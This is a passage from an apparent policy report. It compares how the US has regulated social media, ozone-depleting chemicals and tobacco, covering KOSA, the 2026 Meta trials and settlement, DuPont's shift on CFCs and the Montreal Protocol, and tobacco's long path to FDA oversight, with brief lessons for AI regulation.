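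Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York ruling that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. A rival that didn't moderate had escaped liability in an earlier case. The two rulings gave online services a reason to leave everything up, and Section 230 removed that reason.

Politicians in both parties want to change Section 230, but for opposite reasons. Many Democrats think it lets companies leave up too much harmful material, such as harassment and medical falsehoods, while many Republicans think it lets them take down too much, especially conservative opinion. Allowing lawsuits over harmful posts would push platforms to delete more, and allowing lawsuits over deletions would push them to delete less. Most members of Congress can therefore dislike Section 230 without a majority supporting any one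 replacement.

The two parties have agreed on one significant change. In 2018 Congress removed some of the legal protection for websites that facilitate sex trafficking, by 388 votes to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate. Neither party wanted to defend those websites.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had recently leaked the company's internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. The bill focuses on how platforms treat minors, which avoids most of the dispute over Section 230. Its main provision is a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

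The Senate passed KOSA in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3. A House committee then approved a weaker version. Speaker Mike Johnson, who had concerns about free speech, never brought it to a floor vote, and it died when that Congress ended.

Two versions were moving through Congress in 2026. The House version is part of a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which leaves out the duty of care. The comparison below draws on Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

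| | Senate bill | House package |
|---|---|---|
| What platforms must do | Take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors | Set up and enforce reasonable policies and procedures |
| Which harms count | Eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety, among others | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception |
| Progress in 2026 | Unanimous committee approval in August | Passed the House in June, 267–117 |

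Suppose a 14-year-old develops an eating disorder after Instagram recommends hundreds of dieting videos. The Senate bill would require Meta to take reasonable care to prevent that. The House bill might not require Meta to act, because its list of harms doesn't include eating disorders. But dieting videos are legal, and critics of the Senate bill say companies would remove large amounts of lawful speech to avoid being blamed for someone's distress. Most of the harms on the House list involve conduct that is already illegal, so the House version probably carries less constitutional risk. Free speech groups still oppose it, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects it to push platforms into checking everyone's age.

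The House package began as a Republican bill that left committee on a party-line vote. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, then negotiated changes, including one that lets states pass stricter laws. He had refused to make that concession on privacy in 2022. The compromise passed the House with 267 of 384 votes, 11 more than it needed under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the full House had never voted on children's online safety before.

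Blumenthal had already called the House version "dead in the Senate", as MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reports. His own bill had 76 co-sponsors, more than the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, but Senate leaders hadn't scheduled a vote. Shortly before the October recess, he asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, which takes almost no floor time but fails if one senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. In Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026), members of each chamber describe the duty of care as a red line.

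Senate leaders could have overcome Paul's objection by giving the bill several days on the floor, but they had little to gain because House negotiators had rejected its main provision. By mid-November, supporters of online safety laws were trying to add a different measure to the annual defence bill. That measure would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). KOSA expires in early January if Congress doesn't pass it.

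As with privacy, some supporters of regulation preferred no law to a weak one, partly because platforms were already losing in court. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the House bill would help companies get lawsuits against them dismissed. Pallone answered that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling" and that states could still impose a duty of care. If Cantwell was right, the House bill would have protected children less than no new law. House negotiators also preferred current law to the Senate bill, so neither version could pass both chambers, even though large majorities supported each.

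It's unclear how many members would hold to this position in a vote. Neither chamber has voted on the other's 2026 text, and some of the 76 Senate co-sponsors might accept the House version if it were their only option. Committee chairs and party leaders decide whether they face that choice.

Industry lobbying has probably helped keep the Senate version from becoming law. NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, called the Senate approach a "disastrous censorship regime" but described the amended House bill as a real effort to improve on it. However, Snap and Microsoft had both endorsed KOSA by early 2024. The White House was also generally hesitant to regulate technology companies, and Blackburn was negotiating with it over a package that would have combined KOSA with a federal override of some state AI laws.

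### Two laws that did pass

Congress acted much faster on TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Members introduced a bill on March 5, 2024 to ban the app unless ByteDance sold it, and the House passed it eight days later by 352 to 65. Congress then attached a revised version to a package of military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. President Biden signed the package on April 24, 50 days after the original bill was introduced.

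The sponsors presented TikTok as a threat to national security, and members had heard classified briefings about it. The law threatened one foreign-owned company, whose American competitors stood to gain if it left the market. Senators could stop the TikTok provision only by voting against the aid package too. President Trump had already tried to force a sale by executive order in 2020, but courts blocked him.

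The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, two days before ByteDance's deadline. Trump, who had changed his mind about TikTok, then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and extended the pause several times. In January 2026, ByteDance transferred control of the US business to a group of mostly American investors, keeping a stake of just under 20%. A president can therefore suspend, in practice, a binding law that Congress hasn't repealed. The law is also weak evidence about regulating social media in general because, like the 2022 limits on chip exports, it restricted a rival country and left American companies free to run their products as they liked.

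The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, 11 months after it was introduced. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409 to 2. Teenagers had campaigned for the law after classmates used AI apps to make fake nudes of them, and the First Lady, Melania Trump, supported it. So did large platforms, including Meta, because it required little change to their main business. Some free speech groups warned that companies would delete lawful images to meet the deadline, but few politicians wanted to defend people who post fake nudes.

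A companion bill would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but Mollenkamp reports that the House hadn't taken it up by November. The bill covers much the same conduct as the Take It Down Act but relies on private lawsuits, which also divided the House over privacy. That difference may explain the delay, though House leaders may have had other reasons.

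### State laws and the First Amendment

States have tried to act where Congress hasn't, and courts have blocked many of their laws. Utah passed the first law requiring parental consent for minors' social media accounts in 2023, and Arkansas, Ohio and several others followed. NetChoice sued over most of them. Minors have free speech rights, and judges usually apply *strict scrutiny* to laws that they find restrict speech because of its content. The state must show that the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws survive this test, and federal judges struck down the Arkansas and Ohio laws in spring 2025.

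Rules about design also face First Amendment challenges. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform exercises its own speech rights when it chooses which posts to show and in what order under its content standards. A federal judge blocked California's children's design code twice, in 2023 and 2025.

States have also won some cases. In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. In September, an appeals court left in place most of a California law limiting personalised feeds for minors. In November, another appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14 while the case continued.

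As with guns, opponents of regulation who lose in a legislature can challenge the law in court as unconstitutional. Courts might uphold a gun restriction because it resembles an old law, whereas their ruling on a social media law usually depends on whether the state could have protected children while restricting less speech. Legislators can redraft a law to meet that objection, so a court defeat may delay state regulation without ending it.

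### The trials of 2026

Because Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what users post, lawyers for families have sued over how the platforms are designed. They argue that companies chose to build endless scrolling, "like" counts and personalised feeds, and should be liable for them as a carmaker is for faulty brakes. OPB's *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era* (2026) traces the strategy to the tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s.

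Two juries found against social media companies in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a young woman identified as Kaley, who had started using Instagram and YouTube as a child, won $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The jury found that Meta and Google had designed their products negligently and failed to warn of the dangers. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about child safety on its platforms. In August, EPIC reported a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta in New Mexico.

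In June, the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict. Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that she ruled that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred claims about addictive design. Meta and Google then appealed. The outcome could matter far more than the $6 million, because thousands of individuals and school districts have similar cases pending.

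State attorneys general brought the largest case, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in August. *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes testimony from a former insider, Arturo Béjar, that Meta's own studies found far more harm to young users than the company publicly admitted. The states also questioned the head of Instagram about "Take a Break", a safety feature he had promoted even though few teenagers used it.

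Meta settled in the trial's second week and admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. The main agreement averages about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The judge approved it the same day, according to the legal news service Mealey's (*Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026).

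The changes to Meta's products are more unusual than the payment. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and the apps are largely unavailable to them between midnight and 6 am. Meta must also check ages more carefully, hide like counts and offer a non-personalised feed. An independent auditor will report to the attorneys general, and most of the obligations last ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The daily limit is more specific than KOSA's duty of care, which would largely leave companies to decide how to prevent compulsive use.

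But the settlement binds only Meta and covers only minors. Individuals can't sue over breaches, and parents can lift the time limits. Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026) reports that about $5.3 billion of the money depends on TikTok, Snap and YouTube limiting teenagers' use and reaching their own settlements. The states therefore have a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors, and Meta has a reason to want the same limits on everyone. That could eventually make Meta more willing to accept a federal law, though there is no evidence so far that it will support the duty of care.

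### Failure, delay or displacement?

Social media has no general federal rules almost five years after KOSA was introduced, although it scores better than guns on the five conditions.

| Condition | Social media | Chance of a general federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Industry unity and concentration | A few very large firms, mostly opposed to a duty of care, with some defections | Lower |
| Party division | Wide agreement on protecting children, opposite aims on Section 230 | Higher for children's safety, lower for Section 230 |
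| Visible and traceable harm | Individual tragedies are vivid, but it is hard to prove that an app caused them | Mixed, and improving as trials expose internal research |
| Compliance costs and substitutes | Removing illegal images is cheap, but features that keep people online bring in advertising money | Lower for design rules |
| Other routes to a rule | States and courts are very active, though the First Amendment limits state laws | Mixed, since winning in court makes a weak federal law less attractive |

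On children's safety, state attorneys general have partly filled in for Congress. They used consumer protection law and a 1998 federal privacy statute to obtain binding limits on the largest company without a new act of Congress. Most other platforms face no comparable limits yet. For adults, Congress has come closer to outright failure. Neither the settlement nor KOSA deals with falsehoods, harassment or the way feeds affect politics, and the parties disagree about what a law on those subjects should do.

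Congress's failure to regulate social media could still turn out to be a delay. When Democrats take over in January, Pallone and Cantwell are in line to lead the two committees that handled these bills. But in 2026 they took opposite sides on whether to pass a bill without the duty of care, so the election hasn't resolved that dispute.

The argument already affects AI companies. The House package includes parental controls for AI chatbots, and the Senate committee's August bills would make companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic add privacy safeguards and family accounts (Birnbaum 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The chatbot rules have caused far less conflict than the duty of care, but as long as they are tied to the social media bills, they can fail for the same reason.

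## How did limits on ozone-depleting chemicals pass against industry opposition?

The United States has ended nearly all production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although in the 1970s their makers fought regulation as hard as social media companies do now. DuPont sold the best known of these chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), under the name Freon. By the mid-1970s it had more than half of US production capacity for CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). DuPont and its allies resisted limits for more than a decade before accepting them in 1986, and historians still disagree about why they changed their position.

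CFCs don't burn and aren't poisonous, so they were much safer than earlier refrigerants. Companies used them in refrigerators and air conditioners, as the propellant in spray cans, to make foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs are stable enough to drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

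### The aerosol ban and the stall

DuPont warned that restrictions would threaten more than 200,000 jobs and an industry worth $8 billion a year, and asked for a delay of two or three years while scientists did more research. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). But DuPont also pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health.

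Consumers acted before Congress did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports that Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. In 1975 SC Johnson, a large maker of household products, broke with the rest of the industry and announced it would stop using CFCs. Pump sprays and other alternatives were often cheaper, so the companies that followed lost very little by switching.

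In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health, so the EPA didn't need proof of harm. In 1978 the EPA and other agencies banned CFCs in nonessential sprays. The EPA's part of the ban relied on a 1976 toxic chemicals law that a DuPont executive had helped Congress draft. US aerosol production fell by nearly 95%.

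In 1980 the EPA proposed limiting the remaining uses of CFCs, such as refrigeration and foam, but the proposal stalled. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobbying group that eventually had about 500 member companies. However, Maxwell and Briscoe think the lobbying was hardly necessary. Most people had lost interest once CFCs were out of their spray cans, and President Reagan took office in 1981 opposed to new regulation. The science was also starting to seem less alarming. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1983 it had cut its estimate to 2–4%.

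### Why DuPont changed sides

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone levels over Antarctica in early spring were about 40% lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted a loss of that size. Scientists didn't yet agree that CFCs had caused it, but the "ozone hole" was easy to picture, and it revived the issue. Total CFC use was also growing again, because refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the drop in aerosol use.

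In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began reviewing the evidence and found that continued growth in production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. They recommended holding it at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. That September, the Alliance announced it would accept international limits, and DuPont followed.

DuPont also had commercial reasons to support limits. The two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. The aerosol ban had left US factories with too much capacity, and prices after inflation stayed flat for over a decade. DuPont expected to sell the replacement chemicals for 5 to 10 times as much, with few competitors able to make them. But no customer would pay that price while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to limit CFCs to create a market for the replacements.

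The companies that bought CFCs had little reason to object. At the 1987 price of about $1.50 a kilogram, the coolant in a refrigerator that used half a kilogram would cost 75 cents. At ten times that price it would cost $7.50, still a small part of the price of a refrigerator. The companies did worry about having to scrap equipment that needed CFCs, so they wanted a gradual change.

In Wilson's classification, limiting CFCs began as entrepreneurial politics, because a few producers would bear the costs and everyone would benefit a little. By 1986 it looked partly like client politics, because a few large producers could expect to profit while millions of buyers would each pay slightly more. Maxwell and Briscoe use the phrase "the green and the greedy" to describe the coalition between environmentalists and DuPont.

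DuPont wanted an international rule because a national one had already hurt it. The US had banned CFC sprays while European governments hadn't, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. DuPont also expected strict domestic regulation if industry did nothing, and it preferred a weaker treaty that bound its European rivals too. Business groups want a single federal privacy law for similar reasons. But the privacy law they want would stop states from going further, while the ozone treaty let the US adopt stricter limits, which it later did.

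### The treaty and the laws that followed

The European Community opposed deep cuts, partly to protect its chemical companies. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), who was the chief US negotiator, describes finding an official Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of a French CFC producer.

Reagan's officials were also divided. The EPA and the State Department wanted strong controls, but the White House budget office was sceptical. Congress and the press ridiculed some opponents for arguing that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and the eventual elimination of the chemicals. American industry stayed out of the dispute, and Reagan sided with the supporters of strong controls.

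Countries signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. It required them to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and to halve it by 1998, according to a summary from the Clinton White House. Poorer countries got ten more years. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a producer couldn't escape the limits by moving to one of them. The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 in March 1988, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*.

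The House didn't have to vote on the treaty, and the EPA already had the power to carry it out. Officials explained in a memo held by the National Security Archive that the agency would do so with regulations under the Clean Air Act. Supporters of limits didn't need a new regulatory statute in 1988 because Congress had passed one in 1977, when the public was paying attention. This case fits well with Callander's advice to give an agency authority early, though the authority had little effect between 1980 and 1986, when the administration didn't want to use it.

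The day after the Senate vote, an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over North America, Europe and Asia, and that CFCs were responsible. Within about ten days, DuPont announced that it would stop making them altogether. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end production by 2000, and Congress wrote a phase-out into the Clean Air Act. President George H.W. Bush later moved the US deadline to the end of 1995, after DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

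Congress didn't give DuPont everything it wanted. It taxed CFCs, which captured some of the extra profit that producers would have made as supplies shrank. It also limited HCFCs, replacements that damage ozone less, even though DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with them.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another group of replacements, barely affect the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act as part of a large spending bill, which President Trump signed. The act requires an 85% cut in HFCs by 2036. In 2022 the Senate approved a treaty amendment on HFCs by 69 votes to 27, a much more divided vote than in 1988.

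In May 2026 the Trump administration gave companies more time to stop using HFCs in commercial refrigeration. Eighteen Democratic-led states sued, according to SEJ's *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). Some businesses also objected. *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) reports a backlash from US manufacturers, and HARDI (2026), which represents distributors of heating and cooling equipment, announced a challenge to parts of the rule with two contractors' associations. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule can become its defenders, since relaxing it helps competitors who waited. One Georgia manufacturer, however, is suing because it thinks the delay didn't go far enough, according to *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026).

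### Did the substitutes come first?

People often say that ozone was an easy case because industry already had substitutes. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* reports that DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. In 1986, European producers suspected that DuPont supported limits because it had secretly made a breakthrough.

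Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 likely CFC substitutes. There were few before governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the number wasn't growing. To separate the treaty's effect from general growth in chemical research, Dugoua compared the substitutes with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Dugoua estimated that the treaty raised the number of patents by about 400% using one method and 135% using another. If companies had been hiding finished substitutes, we would expect a rush of patents right after the signing. Instead, patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989.

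The treaty may not fully explain the work on substitutes. The panel's findings, which came six months after the signing, also gave companies a strong reason to expect the end of CFCs. Under either explanation, though, most of the work on substitutes came after governments had begun to commit themselves.

The order of events was different for spray cans and for everything else.

| Date | Commitment to regulate | State of the substitutes |
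|---|---|---|
| 1975–78 | State bans, then a federal ban on most CFC sprays | Already on sale, and often cheaper |
| 1980–81 | EPA proposal for other uses stalls | DuPont knows of candidate chemicals but stops funding the research |
| 1986–87 | Industry accepts limits, and governments agree to a 50% cut | Producers think they can develop most substitutes within five years |
| 1988–90 | Governments move to a full phase-out | Patents rise, and electronics firms switch to other cleaning methods |

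Chemists had known most of the substitutes for decades, but companies still had to test whether they were safe, learn to make them cheaply and redesign equipment. DuPont stopped funding this work when the threat of regulation faded and resumed it when the threat returned. Except in spray cans, the commitment to regulate came before usable substitutes. But DuPont probably wouldn't have supported regulation in 1986 if it had known of no promising substitutes.

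Companies also did a poor job of predicting what would replace ozone-depleting chemicals. Electronics firms, for example, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped needing to clean circuit boards, which cost DuPont its most profitable remaining CFC business. By 2017 only about 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to HFCs and similar gases, according to Andersen and colleagues. Other technologies, leak prevention and doing without the chemicals had replaced the rest. A forecast based on what the industry could sell in 1987 would have missed most of these solutions.

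### Science, fear and the cost-benefit estimate

Congress acted in 1977 on a theory, so scientific proof can't explain the first limits. Even in 1987, Benedick notes, thirty years of measurements showed no significant ozone loss outside the polar regions, and most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly. New evidence explains the pace at which governments later tightened the limits. They agreed to halve CFC production while the science was uncertain, then agreed to end it after scientists had confirmed the damage.

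Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that the US supported the treaty because its benefits to Americans far exceeded its costs. The figures below are in 1985 dollars and come from an EPA analysis from the period.

| | No controls | US acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the US | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
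| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The EPA estimated that the treaty's benefits would be 170 times its costs, and that the benefits would be 65 times the costs even if the United States acted alone. Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165, so the total depends heavily on how much weight distant deaths are given. But even if the EPA had overstated the treaty's benefits tenfold, they would still have been 17 times the costs.

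Reiner Grundmann, a sociologist of science, thinks this account gives the estimate far too much credit. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), he argues that a coalition of scientists and officials won the treaty despite the Reagan White House. He also stresses US producers' interest in putting European competitors under the same limits. Grundmann and Sunstein both rely on Benedick's history of the negotiations. According to Benedick, a study by the president's economic advisers was a major break in the dispute within the administration, because it found that the benefits far outweighed the costs.

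The estimate helped to settle an argument among Reagan's officials in 1987, when the Senate and much of the industry already accepted limits. The timing suggests that it had little influence earlier or elsewhere. It can't explain the 1978 ban, and preventing skin cancer was presumably just as worth the cost in 1982, when no new limits passed.

Fear of skin cancer helps explain why people gave up spray cans, since the danger was easy to imagine and the sacrifice was small. It explains the 1987 Montreal Protocol less well. In a US poll taken that winter, ozone depletion ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents were seriously concerned about it. Some writers think Reagan was influenced by having had skin cancer removed twice, but nobody can test that.

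Commercial interest explains why DuPont, the largest producer, stopped blocking a treaty, and diplomacy helps to explain why the treaty required more than DuPont had offered. The US proposed a 95% cut, the Europeans wanted a freeze, and they compromised on 50%. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, gives most of the credit for the cut to a group of activist US officials who held to an extreme opening position for months. Industry's acceptance of limits in 1986 is compatible with his account, because DuPont at first wanted only a freeze.

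### How ozone scores, and where AI differs

The US adopted its first binding rule four years after Molina and Rowland's paper, ratified an international treaty after 14 years, and ended nearly all CFC production after about 21. Congress, federal agencies and the treaty all contributed.

| Condition | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Chance of a federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Industry unity and concentration | United against limits in 1980, but the largest US producer expected to gain from them by 1986 | Lower, then higher |
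| Party division | Weak, even under a president who opposed new regulation | Higher |
| Visible and traceable harm | Invisible in daily life, but the ozone hole was vivid and scientists traced it to chemicals from a few producers | Higher after 1985 |
| Compliance costs and substitutes | Low for sprays, and a small share of the price of most other products | Higher |
| Other routes to a rule | The EPA had broad authority from 1977, and states had begun to act | Higher |

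These scores look more favourable in hindsight than they did at the time. In 1983 the industry was united, estimates of the damage were falling and the administration was hostile, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected no further limits. In 1986 the Alliance accepted further limits.

The comparison with AI is weakest on substitutes. CFCs were one DuPont product among many, and DuPont could sell its customers a different coolant for much the same purpose. AI models are the main product of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If a law capped how capable a model could be, they would have no equivalent substitute to sell and would probably resist much harder than DuPont did.

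A law requiring safety tests or security measures would be a closer parallel, because companies could comply and keep selling the same product. A developer that already did this work might want the law so that its rivals had to pay for it too, and some AI companies have asked for federal rules. But DuPont expected regulation to raise prices and reduce competition, as well as hold its rivals to the same rules. An AI company's support for regulation would mean as much as DuPont's did only if the company expected a similar advantage.

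## Did tobacco regulation succeed, and how long did it take?

Tobacco regulation eventually succeeded by most measures, but it took 59 years, almost three times as long as the phase-out of CFCs. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes until 2009. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 9.1% in 2025, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026).

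Nearly two-thirds of that fall came before the FDA gained authority over tobacco in 2009, when about 21% of adults still smoked. Fortune (2026) credits taxes, price rises, smoking bans, public education and changing attitudes to smoking in public. States and cities were responsible for much of this, so looking only at Congress would miss most of the progress.

### From the first studies to the 2009 Act

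In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung cancer patients in London hospitals with similar patients who had other illnesses. Only two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the 649 men without it. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham also linked smoking to lung cancer in the United States that year. These comparisons didn't prove that smoking causes cancer, because smokers might differ from non-smokers in other ways. In 1954 the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). In 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health spokesman, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men.

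| Year | What happened | Years since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Surgeon General's report | 14 |
| 1965 | Congress requires a warning on cigarette packets and stops states from regulating cigarette advertising | 15 |
| 1970 | Congress bans cigarette advertising on television and radio | 20 |
| 1998 | A major Senate bill fails, and 46 states settle with the companies for $206 billion | 48 |
| 2000 | The Supreme Court rules that the FDA has no authority over cigarettes | 50 |
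| 2009 | Congress gives the FDA that authority | 59 |

The first two laws harmed the industry less than they seem to have. After the 1964 report, officials at every level of government wanted limits on cigarette marketing, and the Federal Trade Commission planned to make companies warn that smoking could cause death. Congress instead required a single line saying smoking may be hazardous to health. In exchange, it barred states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising for health reasons and kept the commission from acting on advertising for four years.

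Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argue that the companies won in the long run. The warning label helped them in court, because they could say that smokers who sued had bought packets with a warning on them. Eubanks had led the government's racketeering case against the industry, and all three wanted tougher laws than Congress passed.

The broadcast ban had a similar drawback. Federal regulators had required stations that ran cigarette adverts to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages, and that requirement ended when the adverts did. Glantz and colleagues think the anti-smoking messages had affected viewers more than the adverts had. The tobacco companies also moved their marketing elsewhere.

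Congress came close to passing a much stronger law in 1998. The year before, the companies had agreed with state attorneys general to pay $368.5 billion and accept FDA regulation in return for protection from many lawsuits, but the deal needed congressional approval. Senator John McCain's bill raised the payment to $516 billion and dropped most of the legal protection, so the companies turned against it and spent about $40 million advertising against it as a tax increase. In June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed. That November the companies reached a narrower settlement with 46 states, which didn't need congressional approval. The other four states had already settled separately.

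The FDA had meanwhile tried to act without a new law. With President Clinton's backing, it declared in 1996 that nicotine was a drug and issued rules on marketing to young people. The companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the rules by five votes to four. The majority took the weaker tobacco laws that Congress had passed since 1965 as evidence that Congress had never meant the FDA to have this power.

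A bill to give the FDA authority over tobacco failed in 2004. Another passed the House in 2008, when the Bush administration was threatening a veto. President Obama supported giving the FDA this authority, and in June 2009 the Senate passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act by 79 votes to 17.

### How the companies delayed regulation

Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, so historians know their methods unusually well. The companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements stressing how uncertain the science was. They also funded research organisations that would call for more studies. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." Doubt was enough, because a smoker who wanted to keep smoking, or a senator from a tobacco-growing state, only needed a reason to think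 that the question was still open.

The companies also influenced research inside the government. In 1968 the National Cancer Institute set up a working group on smoking that included industry representatives. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who ruled in 2006 that the companies had broken racketeering law, found that the companies used their seats to track the government's plans. They also worked to weaken its attempts to test cigarettes on animals.

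Tobacco companies took some public positions to protect themselves in lawsuits, such as denying throughout the 1980s that nicotine was addictive. Their main defence was that smokers had chosen the risk freely, which is hard to argue if smokers are addicted. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes an internal memo from the Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade group, that called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have."

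Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company, often worked through other businesses. When Massachusetts proposed making tobacco companies disclose cigarette ingredients, Philip Morris polled the public to find out which other industries it could most effectively recruit against the proposal. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes the aim as creating the appearance of broad local opposition. Tobacco companies used the same tactic against cigarette taxes and smoking bans.

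The tobacco companies' most lasting tactic was to accept a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws, as they did in 1965. Where no federal law overrode theirs, states could act despite the industry's influence in Washington. The companies blocked federal fire-safety standards for cigarettes, for example, but New York and then other states adopted their own.

### What broke the deadlock

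Evidence on second-hand smoke weakened a decades-old argument against restricting smoking, that adults may take risks with their own health. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama, a Japanese epidemiologist, reported that among more than 91,000 non-smoking wives, those whose husbands smoked heavily were about twice as likely to die of lung cancer as those married to non-smokers. In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that second-hand smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. The industry disputed both findings, but a waiter or flight attendant who breathed other people's smoke all day clearly hadn't chosen to smoke.

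The evidence also gave the industry better-organised opponents. Smokers who fell ill were scattered and often blamed themselves, so they fit Olson's account of people with little reason to organise. Flight attendants shared an employer and a workplace, so they could campaign together. Congress banned smoking on short flights in 1988 and extended the ban to flights of up to six hours the next year. Glantz and colleagues call this the only unequivocal victory over the industry in Congress.

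Cities and states also banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants. The 1965 law stopped them from regulating cigarette advertising, but not from deciding where people could smoke. By 2005 several states and many municipalities required smoke-free workplaces, according to *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control*. These bans made smoking less convenient and less acceptable, and the industry had to fight them in hundreds of places at once.

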